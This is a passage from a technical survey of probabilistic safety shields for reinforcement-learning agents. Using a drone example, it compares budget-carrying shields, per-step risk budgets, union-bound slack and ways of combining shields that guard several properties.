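An estimate of V that is too low breaks the guarantee. Suppose the computation for the two-leg flight stops too early and gives the landing a value of 0 instead of 0.1. After the first shortcut, the drone is at level 0.111. It proposes the second shortcut and assigns the landing a level of 0.0123. The averaging rule holds, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0123 is 0.111, and the floor rule appears to hold because the estimated value is 0. The drone then reaches the landing with a level of 0.0123, but the real risk there is 0.1, so no choice meets the rules. The violation probability of the flight is 0.271.

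An estimate that is too high can also cause trouble if it is uneven. If the estimate is exact on the second leg, at 0.1, but gives 0.12 for the landing, a drone at level 0.1 has no allowed action, because even the detour leads to a state with a higher floor. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore require an upper bound β that also satisfies

min_a Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · β(s′) ≤ β(s)

in every state that is not bad. This condition guarantees that the safest action always passes. They compute β by interval iteration, which closes in on V from below and above at once.

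With β in place of V, the shield is slightly too strict and may rule out the best safe policy. The loss in reward shrinks to zero as β approaches V, if some policy has a violation probability strictly below ε. Without that margin, any overestimate of V in the starting state would put β above the budget, and the agent could not start.

### The price of a continuous level

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on six tasks, with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm) as the agent.

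| Task | States | Steps per episode | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 40 | 0.001 |
| Colour bomb, small grid | 81 | 100 | 0.05 |
| Colour bomb, large grid | 900 | 250 | 0.05 |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 | 600 | 0.01 |
| Pac-Man with one ghost | over 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

In media streaming, the agent fills a data buffer at a fast or a slow rate and loses a point whenever the buffer is empty. Using the fast rate in more than half of the steps counts as a violation. In the grid tasks, the agent has to reach a goal while avoiding bombs or lava. Each move goes in an unintended direction with probability 0.1 among the bombs and 0.04 at the bridge.

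The shielded agent stayed within the tolerance in every task, during and after training. In the bomb and bridge tasks it reached or nearly reached the maximum reward of 1. It learned a little more slowly than unshielded PPO in most tasks, and much more slowly in the bridge task, where the shortest path crosses the lava and the agent had to find a way round. Two established methods for learning under constraints, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, learned to stay within the tolerance but did not earn good rewards. The test conditions favoured the shield, because such methods converge slowly when the tolerance is very small. With the tolerance raised to 0.5, CPO came close to the best policy in two simple tasks, though it needed far more training than the shielded agent.

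The level adds no work to the advance computation, since β depends only on the original states, but it makes the agent's task harder. The level q can be any number between β(s) and 1, so the extended model has infinitely many states, and the agent has to learn how to act at every level. It must also produce a level for each possible next state, together with a mix of actions that satisfies the averaging rule.

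Hamel-De le Court and colleagues simplify the choice of mix by having the agent name an ordered pair of actions. The shield takes the first if it fits the budget. Otherwise it mixes the two, giving the first the highest probability the averaging rule permits. On the second leg of the two-leg flight, at level 0.111, naming the shortcut first and the detour second yields the shortcut with probability 0.123. Mixes of two actions are enough because the extreme points of the set of permitted mixes never involve more than two. With four actions there are sixteen such pairs, but the levels must also be chosen, and a shield for several properties would need a separate level for each property.

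### Fixed budgets for each step

Goodall and Belardinelli avoid the extra choice by fixing a budget for each time step in advance. The budgets b_0, b_1, b_2, … add up to at most ε. At step t the shield allows an action if the risk of taking it and following the backup policy from then on is below b_t, and otherwise the backup policy acts.

The agent then has only its ordinary actions to learn, but the schedule cannot respond to what happens. In the two-leg flight a shortcut on the first leg requires b_0 to be above 0.19, and one on the second leg requires the same of b_1. With a total of 0.2 the designer has to decide before take-off which leg may have the shortcut. An even split allows neither. Over a 200-step flight, an even split of 0.05 leaves 0.00025 per step, and Goodall and Belardinelli themselves call even splits overly conservative. For runs without a fixed end they suggest

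b_t = 6ε / (π² (t + 1)²),

which adds up to exactly ε. At ε = 0.05 this gives 0.030 for the first step, 0.008 for the next and 0.003 for the one after, so the agent can take a sizeable risk only at the very start.

Their theorem limits the violation probability to ε if the backup policy's own risk from the start is below ε and the step budgets add up to at most ε. These conditions are too weak to guarantee that limit. Suppose the drone must first cross a gap where it crashes with probability 0.1 whatever it does, and then chooses between a harmless detour and a shortcut that crashes with probability 0.1. Let ε be 0.12, b_0 be 0.01 and b_1 be 0.11. The backup policy takes the detour, so its risk is 0.1 and both conditions hold. The crossing's risk exceeds b_0, so the backup policy takes over and makes the same crossing. The shortcut's risk of 0.1 is below b_1, so the shield allows it. If the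 drone takes the shortcut, the violation probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which exceeds ε.

The proof leaves out the backup policy's own risk. The correct bound is the backup policy's risk, measured from the start, plus the sum of the b_t. A designer can restore the guarantee by making the b_t add up to ε minus the backup policy's risk. If the backup policy can avoid all risk, the theorem holds as published.

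Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a budget that starts at ε and changes during the run. After each step, the shield subtracts the action's immediate risk from the budget and divides the rest by the probability of surviving the step. After a shortcut on the first leg, this gives (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.111, the same as the averaging rule. The two methods differ when some next states are more dangerous than others, because this budget is the same in every next state.

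Suppose ε is 0.16 and there is a 0.1 probability that the wind carries the drone into a dead end, where a crash is certain a few steps later. Otherwise the drone reaches an open cell with a harmless detour and a shortcut of risk 0.15. The first step has no immediate risk, so the budget stays at 0.16 and the shield allows the shortcut. The violation probability is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.235, which exceeds ε. Under the floor rule, the dead end gets a level of 1, which leaves at most 0.067 for the open cell, so the shield blocks the shortcut.

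In theory, the level-carrying shield loses no reward, while fixed step budgets can lose a lot. Goodall and Belardinelli found the opposite when they compared the two on four tasks, giving both the true transition probabilities.

| Task | Required safety probability | Level carried in the state: reward | Safety probability | Step budgets: reward | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −25.96 | 0.990 | −21.36 | 0.951 |
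| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 0.933 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Colour bomb, large grid | 0.99 | 19.05 | 0.985 | 26.29 | 0.997 |
| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.966 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

Two safety probabilities fall short of the requirement, but by no more than the statistical error. Step budgets earned more reward in every task. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the extended model's larger set of choices, which grows with the number of actions and next states and is harder to optimise. The optimality theorem guarantees that a best policy exists in the extended model, but a learning algorithm may not find it in the available time.

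The method also works without known probabilities, either by estimating them from experience or by learning the risk of each action directly. The version that learns risks directly reached the required safety probability in five of nine combinations of task and safety rule. In three others it reached about 0.98, short of the required 0.99. In small Pac-Man it reached only 0.894, while the version given the true probabilities reached 0.997. The version that estimates the probabilities reached 0.984 there but earned almost no reward.

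For larger problems, Goodall and Belardinelli combined the shield with a neural network that learns a model of the environment. They set b_t to 0.01 at every step, in episodes of up to 27,000 steps, so they had no bound on the risk over a whole run. The shield still reduced violations. In the arcade game Seaquest, where the rule was that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, the shielded agent's violation rate was about a seventh of the unshielded agent's, and its score was slightly higher. On simulated robots the shield also cut violations sharply, but the shielded agents collected less reward than unshielded ones, and less than half as much in two of the three tasks.

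### A separate test for each history

*Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) develops a planner for vehicles that gather samples in unknown terrain, such as a submarine exploring the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa. It replaces the fixed tolerance with a risk bounding function Δ, which gives the largest acceptable probability of failure for each expected reward. A fixed tolerance is the special case where Δ is constant. The function never decreases, and it flattens as the reward grows, so a mission may take more risk for a much better result but not for a slightly better one.

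Ayton and Williams's planner tests each history separately, without considering the policy's other branches. Let r_k be the immediate risk of the k-th action in a history without failures, and let w be the product of the factors (1 − r_k), the chance of surviving those risks. The history's score is (1 − w) / w, and the planner accepts the history if this score is at most Δ evaluated at the expected reward of its actions. Histories that end in failure score zero. Ayton and Williams prove that the average score over all histories equals the policy's violation probability, so if every score is within the limit, the violation probability is too. Dividing by w makes up for the zeros from failed histories.

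In the two-leg flight with a constant Δ of 0.2, one shortcut gives w = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a score of 0.19 / 0.81 = 0.235. The planner rejects the history because this score exceeds 0.2, although the policy's violation probability is 0.19. Only the two detours pass, which leaves half of the tolerance unused. A constant Δ in effect lowers the tolerance for every history to Δ / (1 + Δ), here 0.167.

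The loss was modest in Ayton and Williams's experiments. On a gambling task with three machines, each with a small chance of breaking down and ending the game, the planner's policy earned 0 to 3.3% less than the best deterministic policy for games of two to eight moves. They then varied Δ for a game of four moves. Where the planner fell short of the best policy, the average gap was 4.5%, with a few peaks above 6%.

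In return, the separate tests make planning faster. The planner was 50 to 600 times as fast as methods that solve the whole problem by linear or integer programming. Combined with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones, it took three minutes to find a policy for a problem with about 3.5 × 10¹³ states. If the search stops early, the guarantee covers only the explored part of the tree.

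### Budgets without a known model

All the strict guarantees so far rest on known transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, drop that requirement by learning a cost critic, a function that estimates the lowest future cost the agent can expect after each action. The critic takes the place of V. The state carries a budget x of expected cost, and for each action the agent proposes a budget y. If the proposals average more than x allows, the shield mixes in the action that the critic rates safest. After action a leads to state s′, the new budget is

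x′ = y − C(s, a) + C(s′),

where C(s, a) is the critic's estimate for the action and C(s′) its estimate for the new state. A drone that lands in a more dangerous state than expected therefore gets a larger budget, as under the floor rule. But the agent chooses only one number per action and cannot decide how to divide the risk among the possible next states. Accordingly, the authors prove that the method keeps the best reward only for deterministic environments, where each action has a single outcome.

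The safety guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic is never wrong by more than Δ_b, the expected cost is at most

x_0 + 2Δ_b / (1 − γ),

where x_0 is the starting budget and γ the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the second term is 2. That is acceptable when the cost limit is 10, but useless for a designer who wants to keep a crash probability below 0.05.

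Discounting also weakens the limit on late crashes. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 200 counts for only 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134 of a crash at the start, so a limit of 0.05 on the discounted cost would permit a 37% chance of crashing at that step. A discounted cost budget suits frequent minor violations, such as driving slightly too fast, better than a single catastrophic one.

The tests compared the method with five others on six simulated robot tasks, with cost limits of 5 or 10 and three training runs per task. The method stayed below the limit throughout training in the two speed-limit tasks, and after a brief initial period in the two tasks that involved circling within a boundary. It sometimes exceeded the limit in the two tasks that involved driving to a goal past hazards. The only other method that kept to the limit in those two tasks earned almost no reward.

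## Adding violation probabilities: the union bound and its slack

A shield that carries a budget level keeps the probability of one kind of violation within its budget, but the drone's operator has set a single tolerance for all three kinds together. The designer adds the budgets and checks the sum against that tolerance. The sum never understates the combined risk, and how much it overstates it depends on how often one flight breaks several rules.

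### Why the sum is an upper limit

Fix a policy, and let N be the number of properties that a run violates. Property i adds one to N in exactly those runs in which A_i happens, so the average of N over all runs is P(A_1) + … + P(A_n). In a run with at least one violation N is 1 or more, and in every other run it is 0. Its average is therefore at least the probability of a violation:

P(A_1 or … or A_n) ≤ P(A_1) + … + P(A_n).

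This is the union bound, or Boole's inequality. It holds however the events depend on each other, so the designer needs no joint model. The designer can therefore replace the single tolerance Λ with budgets that add up to it, as long as every component stays within its own. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) does this in a planner for vehicles such as small passenger aircraft. The passengers set one limit on the probability of entering a storm or a no-fly zone, and the planner splits it into separate limits for every constraint at every time step.

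The count N also gives the exact slack, the amount by which the sum exceeds the true probability:

P(A_1) + … + P(A_n) − P(A_1 or … or A_n) = P(N ≥ 2) + P(N ≥ 3) + … + P(N ≥ n).

The right-hand side is the average number of violations beyond the first. A flight that breaks one rule contributes zero to this average, and a flight that breaks all three contributes two.

### Ten properties at one per cent each

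A designer who knows only the single probabilities can place the combined risk between two limits:

max_i P(A_i) ≤ P(A_1 or … or A_n) ≤ min(1, P(A_1) + … + P(A_n)).

The lower limit holds because the event "at least one violation" includes each A_i. Either limit can be the true value, so no formula that uses only the individual probabilities can narrow the range. For ten properties with a violation probability of 0.01 each, the range is 0.01 to 0.10.

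| How the violations are related | Probability of at least one | Sum divided by true value |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever happen in the same run | 0.100 | 1.0 |
| All are independent | 0.0956 | 1.05 |
| A shared power failure causes 0.008 of each risk, and the rest is independent | 0.028 | 3.6 |
| All ten always happen together | 0.010 | 10 |

The second row is 1 − 0.99¹⁰. In the third row, the power failure occurs on 0.8% of flights and breaks every rule at once, and the ten remaining risks of 0.002 together add just under 0.02.

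The two sides of Boole's inequality are equal when the probability of two violations in one run is zero. Priore and Oishi (2023), in *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Systems*, write that they are equal only when the constraints are independent. The table contradicts this, because independent violations sometimes coincide and each coincidence adds slack.

### When the loss is small

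Ono and colleagues measure the loss as the tolerance Λ minus the true probability of failure. The loss is zero if the violations are mutually exclusive, and (n − 1)/n of the tolerance if they always happen together and the n budgets are equal. They expect practical problems to be closer to the first case, since a vehicle that hits one obstacle does not usually hit another. As a rough model of such problems, they assume that the violations are independent and conclude that the loss is of order Λ².

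A short derivation shows where the square comes from. A run with N violations contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs of violations, which is never less than N − 1 when N is at least 1. The slack is therefore at most the sum of the overlaps P(A_i and A_j) over all pairs. If the violations are independent, each overlap is at most ε_i · ε_j, and these products add up to less than half the square of the total budget:

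loss ≤ Λ²/2.

At the drone's tolerance of 0.05, the slack is at most 0.00125, or 2.5% of the tolerance. At a tolerance of 1%, Ono and colleagues put the true failure probability at about 0.99%, but the exact figure is at least 0.995%. The derivation uses only pairs of violations, so pairwise independence is enough.

A designer could recover even this small loss by assuming the violations are independent and replacing the sum with 1 − (1 − ε_1) … (1 − ε_n), as Jansen and colleagues did for the ghosts in Pac-Man. For three equal budgets and a tolerance of 0.05, this raises each budget from 0.01667 to 0.01695, a gain of 1.7%. But the guarantee then depends on an assumption that the agent can break. If the agent tosses a coin before each flight to decide whether to fly close to the buildings or close to the no-fly zone, crashes and zone violations hardly ever coincide, and the true risk is almost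 the full sum.

### When violations share a cause

The second-order argument fails when one event can break several rules. Suppose the drone loses power, which counts as an empty battery, and the wind carries it through the no-fly zone into a building. If such a failure has probability c and breaks all n rules, the slack is at least (n − 1)c, which is first-order. With c = 0.008 and budgets of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, the slack is at least 0.016, so the true risk is at most 0.034 and about a third of the 0.05 tolerance goes unused.

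Ono and colleagues note that most users set tolerances below 1%, where the loss becomes very small. That is true if the risks are independent: when the ten risks in the table shrink from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss falls from 4.4% of the tolerance to 0.045%. But if the power failure still causes four fifths of each risk, the sum remains 3.6 times the true probability of a violation, because the shared part shrinks in proportion to the rest. An opponent can add another kind of slack, since the worst-case calculations for different properties may assume different moves by the same opponent.

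### Adding risk over time steps

Ono and colleagues also argue that a collision at one time step does not usually imply collisions at other steps. Whether that holds depends on how long a step is. The event A_i is itself a union of events, one for each step at which the drone could be in a bad state. A planner that adds the probabilities of these events counts a run once for every step it spends in a bad state. Suppose the drone enters the no-fly zone on 1% of flights and takes five steps to cross it. The sum over steps is 0.05. If the designer halves the length of a step, the sum becomes 0.10, although the drone flies as before.

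Engineers accept this because a separate limit for each step is much easier to compute with than one limit on the whole run. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) describes this as the historical approach, and *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still divides its joint constraints with Boole's inequality.

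Adding the collision probabilities of individual time steps can greatly overestimate the total risk. Frey, Steiner and How (2020), in *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling*, simulated a car that steered past obstacles for 2.5 seconds and corrected its course 60 times a second. For 50 plans optimised to keep the collision risk below 10%, the true risk averaged 3.2%, while the sum over steps averaged 52%. For 100 plans whose intended path merely missed the obstacles, the true risk averaged 26% and the sum 324%, which is impossible for a probability. Steps that are too long make the sum underestimate the risk, because it misses collisions between steps.

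This slack can make a planner useless. Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation*, warn that finer time steps may leave the planner with no acceptable plan. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (2026) describes a robot arm that pushes a box into a narrow bookcase slot and replans as it goes. Each plan is safe with probability 0.90 over its own horizon, so the union bound on the probability of a violation over T plans is 0.10 × T, which reaches 1 at the tenth plan. Since successive horizons overlap, the bound counts much of the risk more than once.

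Frey and colleagues avoid the double counting by adding up only first violations. A run can leave the safe region for the first time only once, so the probabilities that the first violation falls in each interval add up exactly to the risk of the whole run. Frey and colleagues still have to approximate these probabilities. In the 50 low-risk plans, the estimated risk was on average 0.6 percentage points above the true risk, but in 14% of the plans it fell short by more than a twentieth of the true value, so it is not a strict upper bound.

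The shields that carry a budget level do not have this problem. V_i equals 1 on every bad state, so a run that reaches one counts once, however long it stays there. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, also count each unsafe run once, for systems with continuous states. They add a binary variable that starts at 1, drops to 0 at the first violation and stays there. Its expected value at the end of the run is the probability that the run is safe, so they can compute optimal policies without Boole's inequality.

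A joint shield in effect uses one such variable for all properties, which also removes the slack between properties. But once a run has failed, further violations do not raise the joint violation probability, so the policy with the lowest control cost may cause a failure to save effort afterwards. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this for ordinary control problems and corrects it by minimising the cost of safe runs only. Similarly, a joint shield stops protecting the drone from crashing once it has strayed into the no-fly zone. With component shields, the crash shield keeps to its own budget of 0.03 whatever happens to the other rules, so part of the slack in the sum comes from this stronger guarantee.

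### Subtracting the overlaps

If the designer knows how often pairs of violations coincide, the bound can be tighter. Let S_1 be the sum of the single probabilities, S_2 the sum of the overlap probabilities of all pairs, S_3 the sum over all triples, and so on. The exact probability of at least one violation is S_1 − S_2 + S_3 − … up to S_n. *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union* (2025) recalls that stopping after an odd number of terms gives an upper bound and stopping after an even number gives a lower bound. These are the Bonferroni inequalities, and the first is the union bound.

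Adding more terms does not always tighten the bound. In the power-failure case with ten properties, S_1 is 0.10, S_2 is about 0.36 and S_3 is about 0.96. The two-term lower bound is −0.26, which is useless, and the three-term upper bound is 0.70, seven times the plain sum. The plain sum counts a flight that breaks all ten rules ten times, which is nine too many, but the two-term bound subtracts 45 counts, one for each pair of violations.

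Hunter's bound subtracts the right number. Draw each property as a point and connect the points with n − 1 lines, so that every point is reachable from every other and the lines form no loop. This figure is a spanning tree. Then

P(A_1 or … or A_n) ≤ S_1 − (sum of P(A_i and A_j) over the lines of the tree).

The bound holds because a run that violates k properties has at most k − 1 tree lines between them, since k lines among k points would form a loop, so the run still counts at least once after the subtraction. The tree with the largest total overlap gives the tightest bound. In the power-failure case, each of the nine lines has an overlap of 0.008, so the bound is 0.10 − 9 × 0.008 = 0.028, which matches the true value to three decimals.

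The correction matters much less when the violations do not share a cause. If every pair is independent, the ten-property bound falls only from 0.10 to 0.0991. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) gives an example with larger risks, 0.35, 0.19, 0.13 and 0.20, which sum to 0.87. Pairwise independence lowers the bound to 0.688, the tightest possible under that assumption. Under full independence, the probability of at least one violation would be 0.634.

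Patil and Tanaka (2021), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, tested such bounds on 100 planned paths for a ground robot among randomly placed obstacles. They treated collisions at different time steps as the events and compared the bounds with risk estimates from 100,000 simulated runs per path.

| Upper bound | What it subtracts from the sum | Mean absolute error (%) | Time (seconds) |
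|---|---|---|---|
| Boole | nothing | 40.59 | 0.01 |
| Kounias | overlaps of one event with all the others | 13.34 | 2.42 |
| Hunter | overlaps along the best tree | 8.63 | 2.41 |
| Hunter, simplified | overlaps of successive steps | 10.25 | 0.18 |
| Simulation, for comparison | | 0 | 46.83 |

The simplified version works well because it counts the times the robot enters a collision rather than the steps it spends in one. In the no-fly zone example, the five steps count as one entry, so the sum returns to 0.01. As the steps become finer, Boole's bound quickly rises to 1, while the simplified bound loses accuracy much more slowly.

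In *Efficient Relaxations for Joint Chance Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow*, Baker and Toomey (2016) use a simpler correction for voltage limits in a power grid. A run that violates all n limits counts n times in the sum, so they subtract (n − 1) · P(A_1 and … and A_n), estimating this probability from a small number of samples.

### Overlaps that a shield can rely on

Patil and Tanaka compute their overlaps for a fixed path and controller, but a shield's bound has to hold for every policy the shield allows, and the overlap changes with the policy. The consequences for shields below are derived from the definitions, not from a published result.

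Suppose simulations with the current agent show that a power failure breaks all three of the drone's rules on 0.8% of flights. Adding the three violation probabilities counts these flights three times, so the designer subtracts 0.016 from the sum and raises the crash budget from 0.03 to 0.046. The budgets now add up to 0.066. Later the agent learns shorter routes on which the power never fails. It can then break the rules on 4.6% of flights by flying close to walls, on 1% by cutting past the no-fly zone and on 1% by stretching the battery. If these violations never coincide, the drone breaks a rule on 6.6% of flights, although every component keeps to its budget and the operator accepted only 5%.

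The designer can safely subtract an overlap only if it is present under every policy that the shields allow. The guaranteed overlap of two properties is the minimum of P_π(A_i and A_j) over all allowed policies π. It cannot exceed the lowest violation probability that an allowed policy achieves for either property alone. If the shields allow a policy that never crashes, the guaranteed overlap of crashes with anything else is zero. This is the usual situation. In all four models on which Heck and colleagues tested their shields, some policy had no risk.

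Single probabilities do not help either. From them alone, Baker and Toomey can guarantee only that all n violations coincide with probability at least

P(A_1) + … + P(A_n) − (n − 1),

and only when this number is positive. For ten properties, the single probabilities would have to average more than 0.9. Baker and Toomey themselves expect this version to be no better than Boole's inequality when the risks are small.

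A guaranteed overlap exists when the shared cause is beyond the agent's control. If a power failure strikes every flight with probability at least 0.008, whatever the agent does, the designer may subtract the 0.016. Strictly, the overlap needs to be present only under policies that nearly use up their budgets. But checking that requires a model of all the properties together, and a designer who has one can compute a joint shield directly.

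For a cause the agent can influence, the designer can instead give the cause a budget of its own. Let C be the event of a power failure, and let A_i′ be the event that the drone violates property i before any power failure. Every run with a violation belongs to C or to one of the A_i′, so

P(A_1 or … or A_n) ≤ P(C) + P(A_1′) + … + P(A_n′).

This counts the power failure once, so the bound in the ten-property case is 0.008 + 10 × 0.002 = 0.028. For the drone, the budgets become 0.008 for power failures, 0.022 for other crashes and 0.002 for each of the other two rules, which total 0.034. The designer can add the remaining 0.016 to the crash budget, because the bound requires only an upper limit on P(C). If the agent finds routes without power failures, the true risk falls further below the limit.

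The method requires the designer to identify the shared cause in advance and to add to each component's model a state that records a power failure. Another shield must keep P(C) within its budget. Once the power has failed, the components do not restrict what the drone does, just as the joint shield does not after a first violation.

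## When shields with separate budgets can act together

Budgets that add up to the global tolerance protect the operator only if each shield stays within its own budget while the others are also blocking actions. The usual way to combine shields is to intersect them, so that the drone may take an action only if every shield allows it. As long as the drone takes only such actions, each shield's bound holds, because the proof for a single shield covers any sequence of actions that shield allows. But the shields may have no allowed action in common, and none of the proofs covers what the drone does then.

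### Intersecting shields that tolerate no risk

Carr and colleagues intersect shields for agents that cannot observe their exact state. Such an agent keeps a list of all the states it might be in. The designer cuts the model into submodels, each covering one region and the states one step outside it, and computes a sub-shield for each. A sub-shield blocks every action that could lead from a listed state in its region to a bad state. The proof that the intersection is safe shows that, at each step, if no listed state is bad and the agent takes an action that every sub-shield allows, then no possible next state is bad. This holds because every possible next state lies in some submodel whose sub-shield would have blocked the action if that state were bad.

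This proof does not show that some action is always allowed. Each sub-shield treats the states just outside its region as end points where nothing more can happen. Under these definitions, it may therefore allow a move into a state in the next region where the neighbouring sub-shield blocks every action.

The savings in computing time were large, except on the smallest tasks. Carr and colleagues stopped any computation after 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

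| Task | One shield (seconds) | Sub-shields (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with traps, small | 1 | 2 |
| Maze with traps, larger | 598 | 55 |
| Rover with limited fuel | 816 | 150 |
| Rover with limited fuel, larger | stopped | 860 |
| Escape from a faster robot | 1,510 | 213 |
| Escape from a faster robot, larger | stopped | 9,601 |

Unshielded agents broke the safety rules 3,153 times on average during training, while agents with a single shield or sub-shields never did. During training, 75% of runs succeeded with sub-shields, compared with 90% with a single shield. After training, the success rate was 95% for both. These tests split each task by location, so they do not show how a shield for fuel and a shield for collisions would work together.

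Two such shields can conflict even when each works alone. Suppose the drone comes to a junction with two ways to its landing site. Action a is the long way round, which never causes a crash but empties the battery with probability 0.2. Action b leads through a gap between two buildings, where the drone crashes with probability 0.2 but never runs out of battery. The lowest violation probability is therefore zero for each property. If neither shield tolerates any risk above that minimum, the crash shield allows only a and the battery shield allows only b, so they have no allowed action in common.

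For zero-risk shields, a designer can fix this by marking every state where the shields allow no common action as bad, recomputing the shields, and repeating until no such state is left. The result is the zero-risk joint shield. However, the search for these states covers combinations of the components' states, which the separate models were meant to avoid.

### Why shields for one property never conflict

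Shields with positive tolerances can also be intersected without trouble if they all guard the same property. Heck and colleagues order all shields for one property by permissiveness, from the shield that allows only the safest actions to the one that blocks nothing. Any two shields in this order have an intersection, which allows a choice if both do, and a union, which allows a choice if at least one does. An order with these two operations is called a lattice.

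The result applies to shields in a standard form, which always allow the safest actions and replace any blocked choice with them. Such a shield stays within its tolerance exactly when every policy it allows does. The intersection of two shields allows only policies that both allow, so it is safe if either shield is. Their union can be unsafe even if both are safe. In the five-state model, one safe shield allows the reckless action in s₁ and another allows it in s₂. Their union allows it in both states, and taking it in both makes a violation certain.

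Every shield in the lattice allows the safest actions, so an intersection of shields always contains at least those actions. This argument works only if "safest" means the same thing for all the shields. At the junction, however, the safest action for avoiding crashes is the most dangerous one for the battery.

### Budgets at the junction

Let x be the probability that the drone chooses b. Then

P(A_1) = 0.2x and P(A_2) = 0.2(1 − x),

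and the two always add up to 0.2. With budgets of 0.05 each, the crash shield allows x up to 0.25 and the battery shield requires x to be at least 0.75. No policy satisfies both, although each property alone can have zero risk. With budgets of 0.1 each, the only allowed choice is a fair coin toss between a and b. If the drone's software cannot randomise, the crash shield blocks b, the battery shield blocks a, and the drone has no allowed action.

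| Budgets for crashes and battery | Sum | Allowed probability of choosing b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.10 | none |
| 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.20 | exactly 0.5 |
| 0.20 and 0 | 0.20 | exactly 1 |
| 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 to 1 |

A joint shield with a global tolerance of 0.2 allows a, b and every mix of the two, because each leads to a violation with probability 0.2. The component shields need budgets that sum to 0.4 to allow the drone the same choices. The extra 0.2 does not come from slack in the union bound, which is exact here because no flight breaks both rules.

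The fallback actions cause a separate problem, even when the budgets are large enough. Suppose the budgets are again 0.05 each and the drone has a third action c, turning back, which violates each property with probability 0.02. Both shields allow c. If the agent proposes b and the crash shield acts first, it blocks b and substitutes its own safest action, a. The battery shield then blocks a and substitutes b. The drone flies through the gap and crashes with probability 0.2, four times the crash budget. If the agent proposes a and the battery shield acts first, the drone takes a and exceeds the battery budget instead. A combined shield therefore has to choose its fallback from the actions that all the shields allow.

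It must also account for later states. If c is removed again, the drone might choose at take-off between calling off the flight and flying to the junction. Each property on its own has a lowest violation probability of zero at the junction, so each shield allows the flight on any budget. With a budget of 0.05 for each property, every choice at the junction then breaks a budget. When a shield carries its budget level from state to state, the floor rule prevents such a dead end for one property, but a separate floor for each property is not enough to prevent it for several.

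### Which budgets one policy can meet

A budget vector is a list of budgets (ε_1, …, ε_n), one for each property. It is achievable if a single policy π satisfies

P_π(A_i) ≤ ε_i for every i at once.

Separate shields check only that each budget ε_i is at least V_i in the starting state. At the junction without c, every pair of budgets passes that check, but only pairs with a sum of 0.2 or more are achievable. With c, the achievable set has three corners: (0, 0.2) from action a, (0.02, 0.02) from c, and (0.2, 0) from b. Mixing the actions at neighbouring corners gives the points between them. If the designer lowers the crash budget from 0.02 to 0.01, the drone must choose a and c with equal probability, which raises the battery risk from 0.02 to 0.11.

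The achievable set is always convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. To reach a point on that segment, the drone tosses a weighted coin before take-off to choose between the policies that achieve the two endpoints, and follows the chosen policy for the whole flight.

Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, show how to test a vector with a linear programme, a problem in which every condition is a sum of variables with fixed coefficients. They treat the basic case in which each property has a set of target states and a run ends when it reaches one. Let y(s, a) be the expected number of times that a run visits state s and takes action a there. In every state that is not a target, departures minus arrivals must equal the probability of starting there:

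Σ_a y(s, a) − Σ_s′ Σ_a P(s′, a, s) · y(s′, a) = 1 if s is the starting state, and 0 otherwise.

The probability of reaching a target set is the expected number of arrivals in it, which is also a sum of the y values with fixed coefficients. At the junction, the balance condition is y(a) + y(b) = 1, the crash probability is 0.2 · y(b), and the battery risk is 0.2 · y(a). Adding the two budget conditions gives ε_1 + ε_2 ≥ 0.2, as before. A solution also gives a policy that takes action a in state s with probability y(s, a) divided by the sum of the y values for s.

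Etessami and colleagues reduce other requirements to this case, including "with probability at least 0.97, the drone never crashes". The drone can enter the no-fly zone, fly on and crash later, so the model must record which rules the flight has already broken. Tracking three rules multiplies the number of states by up to eight. The test takes time polynomial in the size of the model, so testing one budget vector is not much harder than computing a single shield on the same model.

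*Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) replaces the linear programme with repeated single-objective computations. In terms of violation probabilities, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Choose a weight for each property and find the policy with the lowest weighted sum of violation probabilities.
2. If this lowest sum is greater than the weighted sum of the budgets, no policy meets the budgets.
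3. Otherwise record the policy's violation probabilities. If some mix of the recorded points stays within every budget, the budgets are achievable. If none does, choose new weights that separate the budgets from the recorded points, and start again.

At the junction without c, with equal weights of 0.5, every policy's violation probabilities have a weighted sum of 0.1. Budgets of 0.05 each have a weighted sum of only 0.05, so the algorithm rejects them in the first round. Budgets of 0.1 each pass that round. If the first round records action a, with violation probabilities (0, 0.2), the second can put all the weight on the battery and record b, with (0.2, 0). Choosing a or b with probability 0.5 each gives (0.1, 0.1), which meets the budgets exactly. In their tests, this method was up to 150 times as fast as the linear programmes and handled models more than ten times as large.

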